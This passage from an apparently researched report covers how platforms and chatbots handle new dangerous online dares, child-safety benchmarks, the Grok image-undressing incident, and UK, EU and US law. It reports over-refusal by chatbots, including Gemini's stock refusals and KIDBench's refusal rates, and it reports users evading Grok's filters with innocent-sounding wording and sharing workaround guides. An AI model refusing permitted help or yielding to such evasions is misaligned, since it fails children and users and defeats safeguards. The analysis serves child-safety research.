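| First-hand videos of a dangerous act | Remove invitations and instructions, and put a notice on searches |
| Confirmed injuries in one area or age group | Tell doctors, poison centres and schools there |
| Confirmed injuries, and a dare that many young people already know | Warn the public, without instructions and with advice on getting help |

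The company should skip steps if the act is obviously deadly. A video of teenagers racing through a junction is reason enough to alert the local police, even if nobody has crashed yet.

### Where the rule fails

The rule is only as reliable as its estimates of harm, and nobody has measured those harms for a new dare. If failing to act does 500 units of harm instead of 50, the threshold for a public warning falls from 37.5% to about 6%. If it does 10 units, the threshold rises to 75%. Two people who agree about the evidence could therefore reach opposite decisions if they estimate the harms differently.

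Using 50 for every response also assumes that all responses work equally well, but a quiet filter change may catch only some of the posts. If it would prevent only 10 units of harm, its threshold is 9%, not 2%.

Weighing deaths against inconvenience is harder still. If a company decides that a preventable death is a million times as bad as a needless block, it should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being real, which would include nearly every rumour. Many people would find that absurd, but a higher threshold implies that the company places a lower value on a life, even if it never states that value.

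Blocking can also lead to deaths. A teenager who has taken too much Benadryl may ask a chatbot about the "Benadryl challenge", and a filter that blocks the challenge's name would prevent the chatbot from advising them to call for help.

The most serious problem is that a public warning can save some people and endanger others. The rule treats a warning as a mistake only if the danger is not real, but even an accurate warning about a real dare can introduce it to new people. Suppose a warning reaches 100,000 teenagers. Of those who already know the dare, 1% would try it, and the warning stops half of them. Of those who first hear of it from the warning, 0.1% try it. The result depends on how many already knew:

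| Already knew the dare | Attempts prevented | Attempts caused | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 90 | 40 more attempts |
| 50% | 250 | 50 | 200 fewer attempts |

With these invented figures, the warning helps only if more than a sixth of its audience already knows the dare. Awareness of NyQuil chicken was probably far below that, since it had fewer than five TikTok searches the day before the date on the FDA's statement. The example also assumes that a warning stops half of those who would have tried the dare, which may be too high. Hilton, who wrote the report on TikTok's survey, argued on Hwb that simply asking young people not to take risks is unlikely to work.

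Even in the second row, the warning leads 50 teenagers to try something dangerous. They are different teenagers from the 250 it protects, and subtracting 50 from 250 does not settle whether it is right to put the 50 at risk.

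## What should a chatbot say about a trend it does not know?

A chatbot's answer creates far less publicity than a public warning, but the chatbot has to reply at once, sometimes about a trend whose name is not in its training data. No company can give its model information about every new dare in time. The main alternative is for the model to assess the act by what it does to the body, property or other people, whatever teenagers call it.

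### Judging the act

Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot that people at school are doing the "Night Bus", which means swallowing a whole packet of allergy tablets and filming the effects. The dare is invented for this example, so no model has been trained on information about it. But an overdose has the same effects under any name, so a model trained on information about the medicine can explain the danger as well as one trained on articles about the dare.

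Judging the act rather than the name also prevents some needless refusals. If the Night Bus turns out to mean riding the last bus home in pyjamas, there is little to worry about, but a filter that blocks the name would stop that conversation too.

Almost any physical activity can injure someone, so the model also needs to judge how dangerous a trend is. It can consider how bad the likely injuries are and whether the person could stop once something went wrong. Eating a very hot chilli hurts, but most people can spit it out. Someone playing the choking game may pass out before they can stop, which is one reason it kills children who play alone.

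All this depends on the user describing the trend accurately. If a teenager leaves out the step that makes it dangerous, the model will assess a harmless version and may approve it.

If a user gives only the name of an unfamiliar trend, the chatbot can't judge whether it is dangerous. If it guesses wrongly from the name what people do, it will have described a new dare to someone who was asking about something else. It should say that it doesn't know the name and ask what people do. Someone who has already taken tablets as part of the trend may not have time for another exchange, so the chatbot should include advice on when to call for help in the same message as the question.

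Code words are harder because a message that uses one can look ordinary, which gives the model no reason to ask what it means. If teenagers call the tablets "tickets", a question about how many tickets you need for the Night Bus looks like a travel question. The rest of the conversation may reveal the meaning. Otherwise, someone has to supply it, for example in the model's system prompt.

Some frightening stories don't involve a dangerous act. The Momo story was about a figure who supposedly appeared and gave orders, and a picture of a sculpture cannot injure anybody. A model that looks only for a dangerous act might reassure the child too quickly. It can still ask whether anyone has been contacting or threatening the child, without first deciding whether the story is true.

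### What live search adds

Soon after the first report of a trend appears, a chatbot can use web search to find out what act the trend's name refers to. It can then judge the act for itself, even if the report is badly written. Search is much less reliable for finding out how many people are doing it, or whether anyone is.

On the day a rumour about a dare starts, an empty search is only weak evidence that the dare is invented. Many dares spread as videos with little text, and reliable articles take longer to appear than rumours, so there may be almost nothing to find even if the dare is real. As a hypothetical example, suppose a rumoured dare has a 10% chance of being real, and a search in the first two days finds nothing for 60% of real dares and 90% of invented ones. An empty search then lowers the chance only to about 7%. If a search two weeks later finds nothing for just 5% of real dares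 but still 90% of invented ones, an empty search at that point lowers the chance from 10% to about 0.6%.

A search that returns many articles can also mislead the model if they all copy one report. The model should count original sources instead of articles, but often it can't, because many articles cite only "police" or "parents". It must also leave out instructions for doing a dangerous trend, even when they come from a page written as a warning, as Alexa's did.

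### Chatbots and fresh conspiracy theories

*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how seven chatbots respond to conspiracy theories, offers some evidence on how chatbots handle new rumours. Between 30 October and 16 December 2024, the researchers asked the chatbots 5 to 15 scripted questions about each theory, worded as a "casually curious" person might ask them.

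Five of the theories were old and thoroughly debunked:

- Aircraft trails contain harmful substances.
- Someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy.
- The US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 or let them happen.
- Barack Obama was born in Kenya.
- A plot exists to replace white populations.

The other four were in the news at the time:

- Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton.
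- Haitian immigrants were eating pets.
- The July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump was staged.
- Trump or his advisers rigged the 2024 election.

Most chatbots usually countered the theories with facts. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, did so most consistently and also pointed people to reliable sources. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, about two-fifths of the total, judging by the size of the dataset. Grok-2 Mini's "Fun Mode" joked about whether Trump had rigged the election and left the answer open. It also directed people who asked about the 2001 attacks to websites that promote the conspiracy theory about them.

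The chatbots that FitzGerald and colleagues tested handled the Hurricane Milton story, which was only weeks old, about as well as the theories about 2001 and Obama. They did worst on the Kennedy assassination, which had been the subject of books and documentaries for 60 years. These results are more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that companies had protected their chatbots selectively, concentrating on racism and a few famous theories, and that chatbots were largely ineffective against emerging ones.

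One possible explanation is that a model can reject the claim that someone steered Hurricane Milton without any information about that storm, but it needs recent news to assess whether someone rigged a particular election. If so, claims about how the world works are easier for a model to handle than claims about recent events, just as a described act is easier to assess than a name alone. But four new theories are too few to test this, and Gemini's refusals on election topics also lowered the results for the stories about Trump.

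The audit's results on live information were also mixed. Perplexity did best, but Grok, which displayed current posts from the social network X beside its answers, often presented the conspiracy theory as a serious alternative. The two products differ in many other ways, so this is not a fair test of search. FitzGerald and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kuai and colleagues, who asked Microsoft Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in five languages. Some answers contained minor errors and others were entirely false.

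All seven chatbots are now two years old, and current models may do much better. The audit used only single questions in English about American events. Its main recommendation should stay useful longer than its scores. A blacklist of theories cannot keep up with new ones, so FitzGerald and colleagues suggest training chatbots to recognise conspiracist ways of asking questions on any topic. They also warn that a blunt refusal may send a curious person to a worse source, though they did not test how people reacted to the answers.

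### Company rules for teenagers

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17: put their safety first, encourage support from people offline, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what to expect. ChatGPT should take extra care with several subjects, including "dangerous activities and substances" and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. When a conversation becomes risky, it should offer a safer alternative and suggest that the teenager talk to someone they trust. If the danger is immediate, it should urge them to contact emergency services.

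Several OpenAI pages mention viral challenges. *Introducing parental controls* says that a teenager's account automatically shows fewer of them once a parent links to it. *Our approach to age prediction* says that the restriction also applies to accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18, and that it covers challenges that "could encourage risky or harmful behavior in minors". *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) and the help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describe much the same protection.

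These pages promise less exposure to risky challenges but don't explain what ChatGPT should do when a teenager brings one up. Refusing to discuss the challenge at all could reduce exposure, but it would fit badly with the commitment to treat teenagers like teenagers.

It is also unclear how well the protection works. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced that the company had begun to publish test results for users under 18. The tested subjects it lists are self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. The same page lists dangerous activities as a protected subject but not as a tested one, although the list of tested subjects may be incomplete. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* points out that OpenAI does not guarantee that every answer will be appropriate.

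Anthropic and Google have general rules that cover some of the same cases. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) classifies all 14 categories in Anthropic's usage policy as describing what a user is trying to do, and all four of Gemini's safety filters as describing what the model produces. Such rules can prohibit instructions for a dangerous dare, but they give a model little help in answering a frightened 12-year-old.

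### When the child has already named it

*Advice for schools on responding to online challenges* (2022), from the British online safety charity Childnet, tells staff to avoid naming a challenge to pupils or parents because doing so could spread it. Hwb gives Welsh schools the same advice and adds that focusing on one challenge may miss a chance to teach pupils how to deal with any challenge.

This advice is about messages to a whole school, in which many readers have never heard of the challenge. A child who asks a chatbot "Is the Night Bus real?" already knows the name, so applying the advice literally and avoiding the subject would protect nobody and might suggest that the subject is shameful. Childnet also tells schools to give worried children a set time and place to talk to a named member of staff, and a chatbot answering one child is much closer to that conversation than to a message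 to the whole school.

The child may know the dare's name but not the method, so the answer can explain that it involves taking too much medicine without giving the product or the amount. The answer should also leave out other names for the dare, hashtags, and similar dares. The chatbot should be more cautious in a group chat, where the answer also reaches people who didn't ask.

### What child-safety tests measure

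KORA, a public benchmark of child safety in AI models, comes closest to testing for dares. It includes "dangerous stunts" in its risk on violence and physical harm. A separate risk covers a model that "encourages participation in dangerous viral challenges", but that risk also includes gambling, loot boxes and high-pressure spending, so a model could score well on it because it handles gambling well.

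The test simulates conversations of several turns with children of different ages. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin reported results for models from nine companies across 25 risks. On average, a model failed nearly half of the scenarios. The median score was 75% for Anthropic's models, 55% for OpenAI's and 13% for Mistral's. OpenAI's best and worst models were 53 points apart. These scores come from the first version of KORA, whose makers planned to release a second in May 2026. Herlin gave no separate score for challenges.

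KORA ran every test twice, once normally and once after telling the model that it was talking to a child of a given age. Every model improved, by 26 points on average, and by 27 in the two groups of risks that include stunts and viral challenges. The models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed but did not apply it by default. A company that has estimated a user's age should therefore give the model that estimate.

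Models that more often suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult also scored higher overall (R² = 0.77, so differences in this habit accounted for 77% of the variation in scores). Admitting uncertainty was less strongly linked to overall scores (R² = 0.31). Neither correlation is proof that the habit makes children safer. Graders may reward an answer for mentioning an adult, and models from the same company tend to share habits, so the 32 models provide fewer than 32 independent results.

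*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) also found that the child's age matters. Its test of chatbot answers to children aged 7 to 11, KIDBench, put 500 questions to 13 models. The questions were based on situations that parents, teachers and carers had described online, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Wording that suggested a child was speaking raised the average score by 0.89 points, and telling the model the child's age raised it by 1.67. But the wording that suggested a child also raised the share of answers containing factual errors from 3.4% to 7.6%. A simpler answer may drop a detail that made it correct, so a company should check that its child-friendly answers about medicines are still accurate.

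When nothing indicated a child's age, a quarter of the answers were refusals that offered no guidance. For questions about self-harm, the share was 84%. KIDBench counts such refusals as failures, so a model cannot get a good score by refusing everything.

"Tell a trusted adult" can also be poor advice. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be harming the child. About 25% recommended a parent or family member without qualification, and only 31% clearly recommended an adult outside the situation.

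Separate filters have done worse than the best models. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested widely used filters on 12,449 snippets of conversation, some real and some generated by a model. F1 ranged from 0.09 for OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.73 for NVIDIA's Aegis. A filter that the team trained on its own data reached 0.88. The low scores are partly because general filters were never built to detect many of the risks tested, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

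### A danger in the child's own words

Egal and Taskin begin their study with a girl who asks a chatbot for help with homework about volcanoes. She also says that her arm is sore and that her mother's boyfriend loses his temper if she gets something wrong, and the chatbot responds by helping with the homework.

They searched 17 sets of safety rules and tests, including KORA and Llama Guard, for a category that would cover her message. Of the 144 categories with clear enough definitions, 104 described the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's condition or the effect on the user. None covered harm that another person was doing to the child. Some filters do check the user's messages, but they check them against lists of forbidden content, none of which includes a sore arm.

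In August 2026 the two researchers also tested six chatbots on five invented conversations. None of the 30 responses earned the top score, which required an open question that did not suggest an answer, such as an invitation to say more about what happened. In one conversation, a child reported a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret. All six chatbots recognised the harm and refused to help hide it. Only one of the 24 responses to the other conversations scored as high.

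The experiment is small, and the scoring was difficult. The researchers initially agreed on 24 of the 30 scores. They disagreed on the other six, which covered every response to the conversation about the friend, and later decided those scores together.

Still, their finding matters for online trends. A child being blackmailed by a group such as 764 may mention it as casually as the girl mentioned her arm, perhaps by asking whether a "game" with secret tasks is normal. The child isn't asking for anything dangerous, so a filter may not react. If it did, it would usually block the message and end the conversation just as the child had started to talk. Alerting a parent automatically could be dangerous if the parent is causing the harm. Egal and Taskin also warn that a very sensitive detector would flag thousands of ordinary complaints about being shouted at.

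These tests measure whether a model treats children appropriately, but none appears to report separate results for trends that began after the model's training cutoff. The results therefore don't show whether a model can still treat a child appropriately when the child mentions such a trend.

### A worried parent

In this and the next two examples, all the trends are invented. A mother writes that a figure called the Paper Man is appearing in children's games and ordering them to hurt themselves. She asks whether it is real and whether she should warn her daughter, who is nine. The chatbot searches the web and answers:

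> I can't confirm this. I found four articles and a letter from a school, but they all go back to one Facebook post from Tuesday, and none of them identifies a child who was contacted or hurt. Similar stories have often turned out to be false, but it's too early to be sure about this one. I wouldn't show your daughter the picture or mention the name. You could ask her to show you what she's been playing, and whether anything online has upset her. If someone has been sending her messages, asking her to keep secrets or threatening her, I'd save the messages, tell her she isn't in trouble, and contact the police.

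The answer gives her what the search found and the sources, so she can see why the chatbot is doubtful. A percentage would sound more exact than the evidence allows. "It's a hoax, don't worry" would be more comforting and probably true, but it could be disastrous if somebody really is threatening the girl. The advice in the second paragraph is useful whether or not the threat is real.

Without web search, the chatbot would have to say that it has no information about the Paper Man and that the story may be newer than its training data. It should not treat its ignorance as a sign that the story is false.

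### A teenager who wants to take part

A 15-year-old asks how to do the Night Bus challenge. The search finds nothing, so the chatbot replies:

> I don't know that one. What do people do in it? If you or a friend have already tried it and feel ill, get medical help now and don't wait for my answer.

If he explains that people wear pyjamas on the last bus, the chatbot can help him plan it and remind him to arrange a way home. Instead, he writes that they take a whole packet of allergy tablets and film what happens. The chatbot answers:

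> I won't help with that, because it can kill you. Too much of that medicine can cause seizures and stop your heart, and someone can look fine at first. You can't tell from a video what happened to the person afterwards. Have you or anyone you know taken any? If so, call a poison centre or an emergency number now, even if everyone feels OK. If people are pushing you to do it, I can help you work out what to say to them. Is there an adult you'd be comfortable telling?

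The chatbot is uncertain about the trend, but it can say that the overdose is deadly without knowing how many people are doing the Night Bus. It explains why it is refusing, because a teenager who gets only a refusal still has the videos. It leaves out the dangerous amount, since he could read that as a limit to stay under. It also doesn't mention that the dare resembles the Benadryl challenge, because that would give him another name to search for.

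He may be lying about his age, or he may be a researcher or a worried brother. The answer would suit any of them, so the chatbot does not have to find out who he is before replying.

### A teacher with a warning to send

A teacher pastes in a message from another school, which says that the "Red Door challenge" has put children in hospital. She wants help turning it into a letter to all parents that evening. The chatbot finds no other source and answers:

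> I'd hold off on naming it tonight. The message doesn't say what children do, which hospital treated them or who confirmed it, and I can't find another source. A letter naming it could lead pupils to look for it. Have any of your pupils mentioned it or been hurt? Either way, I'd pass the message to your head teacher and safeguarding lead, who can ask the other school where it came from. If you want to send something now, you could use this: "If your child sees anything online that worries them, they can talk to [name] in [room] at [time]. Please ask your child what they have been watching, and let us know if anything concerns you."

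Refusing to write the letter would achieve little, because the teacher could forward the original in a minute. The draft gives her a letter she can send whether or not the story is true. It follows Childnet in offering a named person, a place and a time, and Hwb in involving the head teacher and the member of staff responsible for safeguarding. In Britain they could also call the Professionals Online Safety Helpline, which both organisations recommend.

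If the teacher replies that two Year 9 pupils burned their hands at lunch doing the Red Door challenge, the school now has its own evidence, and the chatbot should help her write to that year group's parents the same evening. The letter should describe the injury and its treatment and make clear that children at the school are doing the challenge, but it still doesn't need to explain how the challenge is done.

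## How quickly do companies change their rules, and what does the law require?

In December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok's account posted the results publicly on X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, so both companies could watch the trend on their own service. A lack of information about the trend therefore does not explain what happened, although it may be why chatbots mishandle other new trends.

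### The requests to Grok

Grok's account on X had been able to edit images since the spring of 2025. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes two later changes that made abuse easier. In July, a new model kept people's faces more recognisable after an edit. In late December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted.

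The timeline draws mainly on the commissioner's report and on Harrison Dupré's *Live Coverage*, a day-by-day record for the news site Futurism.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20–22 December 2025 | More users find that Grok will produce revealing images of real people |
| 23–24 December | xAI adds the "Edit Image" button |
| 28 December | X starts its crisis protocol; Grok's account apologises for an image of two young girls |
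| 31 December | Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 2 January 2026 | India gives X 72 hours to report on its countermeasures |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacts X |
| 8 January | xAI restricts what Grok's account will produce and limits its image tools to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
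| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | xAI extends the restrictions to the rest of X and to Grok's own app and website |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 11 June | Canada's privacy commissioner finds that both companies broke the law |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation to illegal content and complaints |
| November | Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX, which now owns both companies |
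| 2 December | An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools takes effect |

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. It conservatively estimates that 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk has sued, put the share of sexualised images of men, women or children at 65%.

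The group's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000. The group's definition also included people in underwear or swimwear, so some of these images may have been legal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports the estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is a stronger claim than the sample can support.

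### Eleven days

X told the Canadian commissioner that it had learned of the problem on 28 December and started its crisis protocol that day. The first technical restrictions came eleven days later, and restrictions on Grok's app and website came seventeen days after the protocol started. At least 93% of the images that Grok's account posted between 22 December and 8 January appeared after X started the protocol.

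xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited "depicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner", so the company also needed only to enforce an existing rule.

Enforcement was partly a technical problem. X and xAI said users got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words, and some of xAI's filters did check for particular words, such as "child". A filter that catches most disguised requests could well take more than eleven days to build. But xAI could have switched off image editing on one account much sooner. When X limited the account's image tools to paying users on 8 January, the number of images fell sharply.

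A staff shortage may have contributed. Vergnolle cites reports that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That could explain slow work on a filter, but it hardly explains a failure to pause the feature.

X also had a commercial reason to leave it on. On 6 January its head of product wrote, without mentioning the images, that engagement had just reached the highest level in the company's history. Oregon and Virginia allege that Musk's companies gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. X replied that it had "acted promptly" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The record engagement shows that X had something to lose from a pause, but not that anyone delayed for that reason. The Canadian commissioner called the companies' response "insufficient and untimely".

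### The outcome so far

The restrictions reduced the problem. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of the Grok images it analysed from the end of December. On 13 and 14 January, the share in its samples was close to 10%, according to the Canadian report. X said its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations", but the commissioner objected that nobody could tell what total had been halved.

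Outside X, the restrictions seem to have worked less well. Journalists reported on 15 January that Grok's app and website still produced nude images of real people, a day after the date xAI gave for restricting such images. In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, and guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

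The Canadian commissioner recommended that the companies suspend the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked, but they refused. "I can't force them to do it," he said in BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). The companies accepted his other recommendations, including an annual independent audit.

Ofcom can impose fines, but eleven months after opening its case it had not published even a provisional finding. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December. Regulators may have had some effect in the first weeks, since X announced its wider restrictions two days after Ofcom's investigation began. But X had already made its first changes by then, so the timing is weak evidence.

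### A prank that was harder to see

In October 2025, teenagers used AI image tools to add a homeless man to photos of their homes, then sent the photos to their parents as if he had walked in. Some parents called the police, and police forces in the United States and Britain asked people to stop.

In the prank, an AI company could see the request to add a man to a living room, but not the text message that claimed he was real. A film student might make the same request, so a filter would have been a poor answer. A visible label on AI-made pictures might have helped more. With Grok, by contrast, the harm was visible in the picture itself, which the company's own account published.

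### What an urgent rule could look like

X has published little about how its crisis protocol works. In the privacy assessment it updated in March 2026, X mentions the protocol without describing its steps and claims that the incident "evidences the effectiveness" of the protocol.

Suppose that xAI had issued this invented rule on the day it learned of the problem:

> Grok's account on X does not edit photographs of real people. The safety manager on duty issued this rule at 18:00 on 28 December, and a second manager must confirm it within 24 hours. The evidence is public posts in which the account undressed people, including children. The tests cover known workarounds and ordinary requests that should still succeed. Someone who did not write the rule will review it on 11 January. A person checks complaints about wrongly blocked requests.

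Sunday, 28 December 2025 fell between two holidays, so someone working that day needs the power to act. That person should be someone whose performance is not judged by how many people use the feature.

A few public posts would have been enough evidence for this rule, because the images were harmful in themselves and xAI could have lifted the pause at any time. A rumour about a dare would need more checking.

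A complete halt would also have taken the feature away from people who wanted a different background in a holiday photo. But if 41% to 65% of all Grok's images were sexualised, it would have stopped about as many abusive images as harmless ones. A narrower rule is easier to get around. After X banned edits that put real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", Grok mostly refused bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

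Once the emergency is over, the company can make the rule part of a permanent one. TikTok did something similar after its November 2021 survey. In February 2022 it announced a separate policy category for dangerous acts and challenges, which it had grouped with suicide and self-harm. That took about three months, which is too slow for an emergency, but with a permanent category moderators don't need a new rule for each dare.

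Dated policy versions help outsiders check what a company changed. OpenAI published several dated versions of its Model Spec in 2025, and Anthropic dates its system prompts. But dated policies would not have shown what changed with Grok, because the written ban stayed in place while enforcement changed. A useful public record would also need to include the dates when filters and restrictions took effect.

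Appeals matter more when a company adopts a rule urgently, because the rule has had less testing. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires most online platforms to give reasons when they remove a post and to give users at least six months to complain. Platforms may not use software alone to decide a complaint. Chatbot users usually have no comparable way to appeal a refusal, although a company could offer one with a button beside the refusal.

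### Should emergency rules have an end date?

There are good reasons to let an emergency rule run indefinitely. Nobody knows in advance how long a trend will last, and some trends return, as the Benadryl challenge did in 2026. People were still sharing ways around Grok's restrictions in June, so an automatic three-month expiry would have lifted the restrictions while users were trying to defeat them. Renewing rules also takes staff time that a small safety team may not have.

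But a rule written in a hurry may be wrong, and nobody has to look at it again unless a review date is set. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made. It dropped that rule in May, after the origin of the virus came into serious dispute. In 2023 its parent company, Meta, was still removing about 80 claims about the disease. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, told the company to reassess each one.

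An open-ended power is also easier to abuse. A platform that can call anything an emergency could use that power against posts that merely embarrass it. The DSA sets a time limit on the European Commission's crisis powers. In a serious crisis, the Commission can require very large platforms to take special measures for up to three months, and it can extend that period by up to three more.

The case for a deadline is stronger, provided it forces a decision instead of automatically ending the rule. A rule that blocks mostly harmless material should lapse unless somebody renews it. A rule against severe and irreversible harm can stay in force until the review is complete, so that a missed meeting doesn't reopen the feature.

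### Where the law demands speed

The firmest deadlines apply to intimate images, not dares. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeted and Ignored* that new US and UK rules require nonconsensual AI-made intimate images to be removed within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. A removal deadline helps the person in the picture, but it would not have stopped Grok from generating more such images.

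More generally, Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to minimise how long the most serious illegal content stays online and to take it down "swiftly" once they know of it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Under the DSA, a company that hosts illegal content can lose its protection from liability if it knows about the content and does not act "expeditiously".

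The EU has since moved towards prevention. Its new ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies must have adequate safeguards before they put a system on the market, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Many of Grok's bikini pictures might fall outside the ban on intimate images of adults, because they did not show intimate parts or sexual activity.

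### Dares under the UK Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act's list of content harmful to children includes anything that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for a challenge or stunt "highly likely to result in serious injury". A separate entry covers encouraging people to take a harmful quantity of a substance, which fits the Benadryl challenge. Since 25 July 2025, platforms that children are likely to use have had to protect them from such content with proportionate systems and processes. The Act sets no fixed deadline for removing a dare.

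The "highly likely" test fits the choking game poorly because most players survive. If the test applies to each attempt, it might exclude a dare that has killed dozens of children. The Act also covers content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children, so a platform could not safely ignore the game. Neither provision depends on a dare's name, so Parliament does not have to amend the law whenever teenagers invent a new dare.

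Chatbots are a different matter. In February 2026 Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not regulate a chatbot at all if it meets three conditions:

- People can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users.
- It does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers.
- It cannot generate pornography.

Whether the rules cover a picture can therefore depend on where Grok makes it. Ofcom could investigate X, where users saw the images, but not the separate Grok service, where illegal images were created. The gap also affects dares. The Act's duties on harmful content do not apply if a chatbot explains a dangerous stunt to one child from what it learned in training, but they may apply if it finds the same instructions through a web search. Ofcom said that any change was up to the government and Parliament, and that the government was looking at how to regulate chatbots.

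### Minors and crises under the DSA

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. Very large platforms must also assess the risks of their services every year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then reduce the risks they find. These duties require a reasonable system, so a platform can miss one dangerous video without breaching them.

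Assessing a feature before launch is better in principle than reacting quickly afterwards, but X's record shows how easily a company can avoid the assessment. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although it was part of the platform. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed Grok before adding its functions to the platform.

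The Commission can also bring a case over the duty to protect minors when no single dramatic event has prompted it. In July 2026 it accused TikTok of failing to meet the DSA's safety standards for minors, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

A new online dare would almost never trigger the Commission's crisis power, which requires a serious threat to public security or public health across the EU or a significant part of it. The heaviest duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA) fall on very large platforms and search engines, so the law applies most easily to a chatbot that is part of one, as Grok is.

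### Italy and the "French scar"

In March 2024 Italy's competition authority used consumer protection law to fine three TikTok companies a total of €10 million over the "French scar" trend, in which teenagers pinched their cheeks until they left a mark. It found that TikTok had not done enough to monitor content that could endanger minors and vulnerable people, had not properly applied its own guidelines, and had kept recommending such videos through its algorithm.

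The authority fined TikTok for having an inadequate system, not for missing a deadline. It reached its decision about a year after opening the case, long after most teenagers would have moved on.

TikTok disagreed with the decision. It said that it had already hidden the videos from users under 18, and that Italians had searched for the trend only about 100 times a day before the authority announced its investigation. The search figure has the same weaknesses as TikTok's search numbers for NyQuil chicken. But if it is right, the authority's announcement may also have introduced more people to the trend.

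### Anderson v. TikTok

Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died in 2021 after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of the blackout challenge to her. Her mother sued, but a trial court dismissed the case under Section 230, a 1996 US law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

In August 2024 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit revived much of the case. It reasoned that TikTok's selection and recommendation of a video is TikTok's own expression, and that Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's expression. The court suggested that it might have ruled differently if the girl had searched for the challenge herself.

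The ruling allowed her mother to continue trying to prove that TikTok was responsible for her death. The full court declined to rehear the case, which went back to the trial court. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about Facebook's algorithm, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. Whether a family can sue over a recommended dare may therefore depend on where in the United States it files the case.

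A chatbot writes its own answer, so the Third Circuit's reasoning might apply to it even more strongly, but that case did not concern a chatbot.

Lawsuits like this one set no deadline in advance. A jury may have to decide years later whether a company took reasonable care given what it knew or should have known. Companies therefore have a reason to act quickly once they discover a dangerous dare, but also a reason not to look hard for one, because any internal alert can become evidence that they knew. A court can weaken the reason not to look by also holding companies responsible for dangers that a reasonable search would have found.
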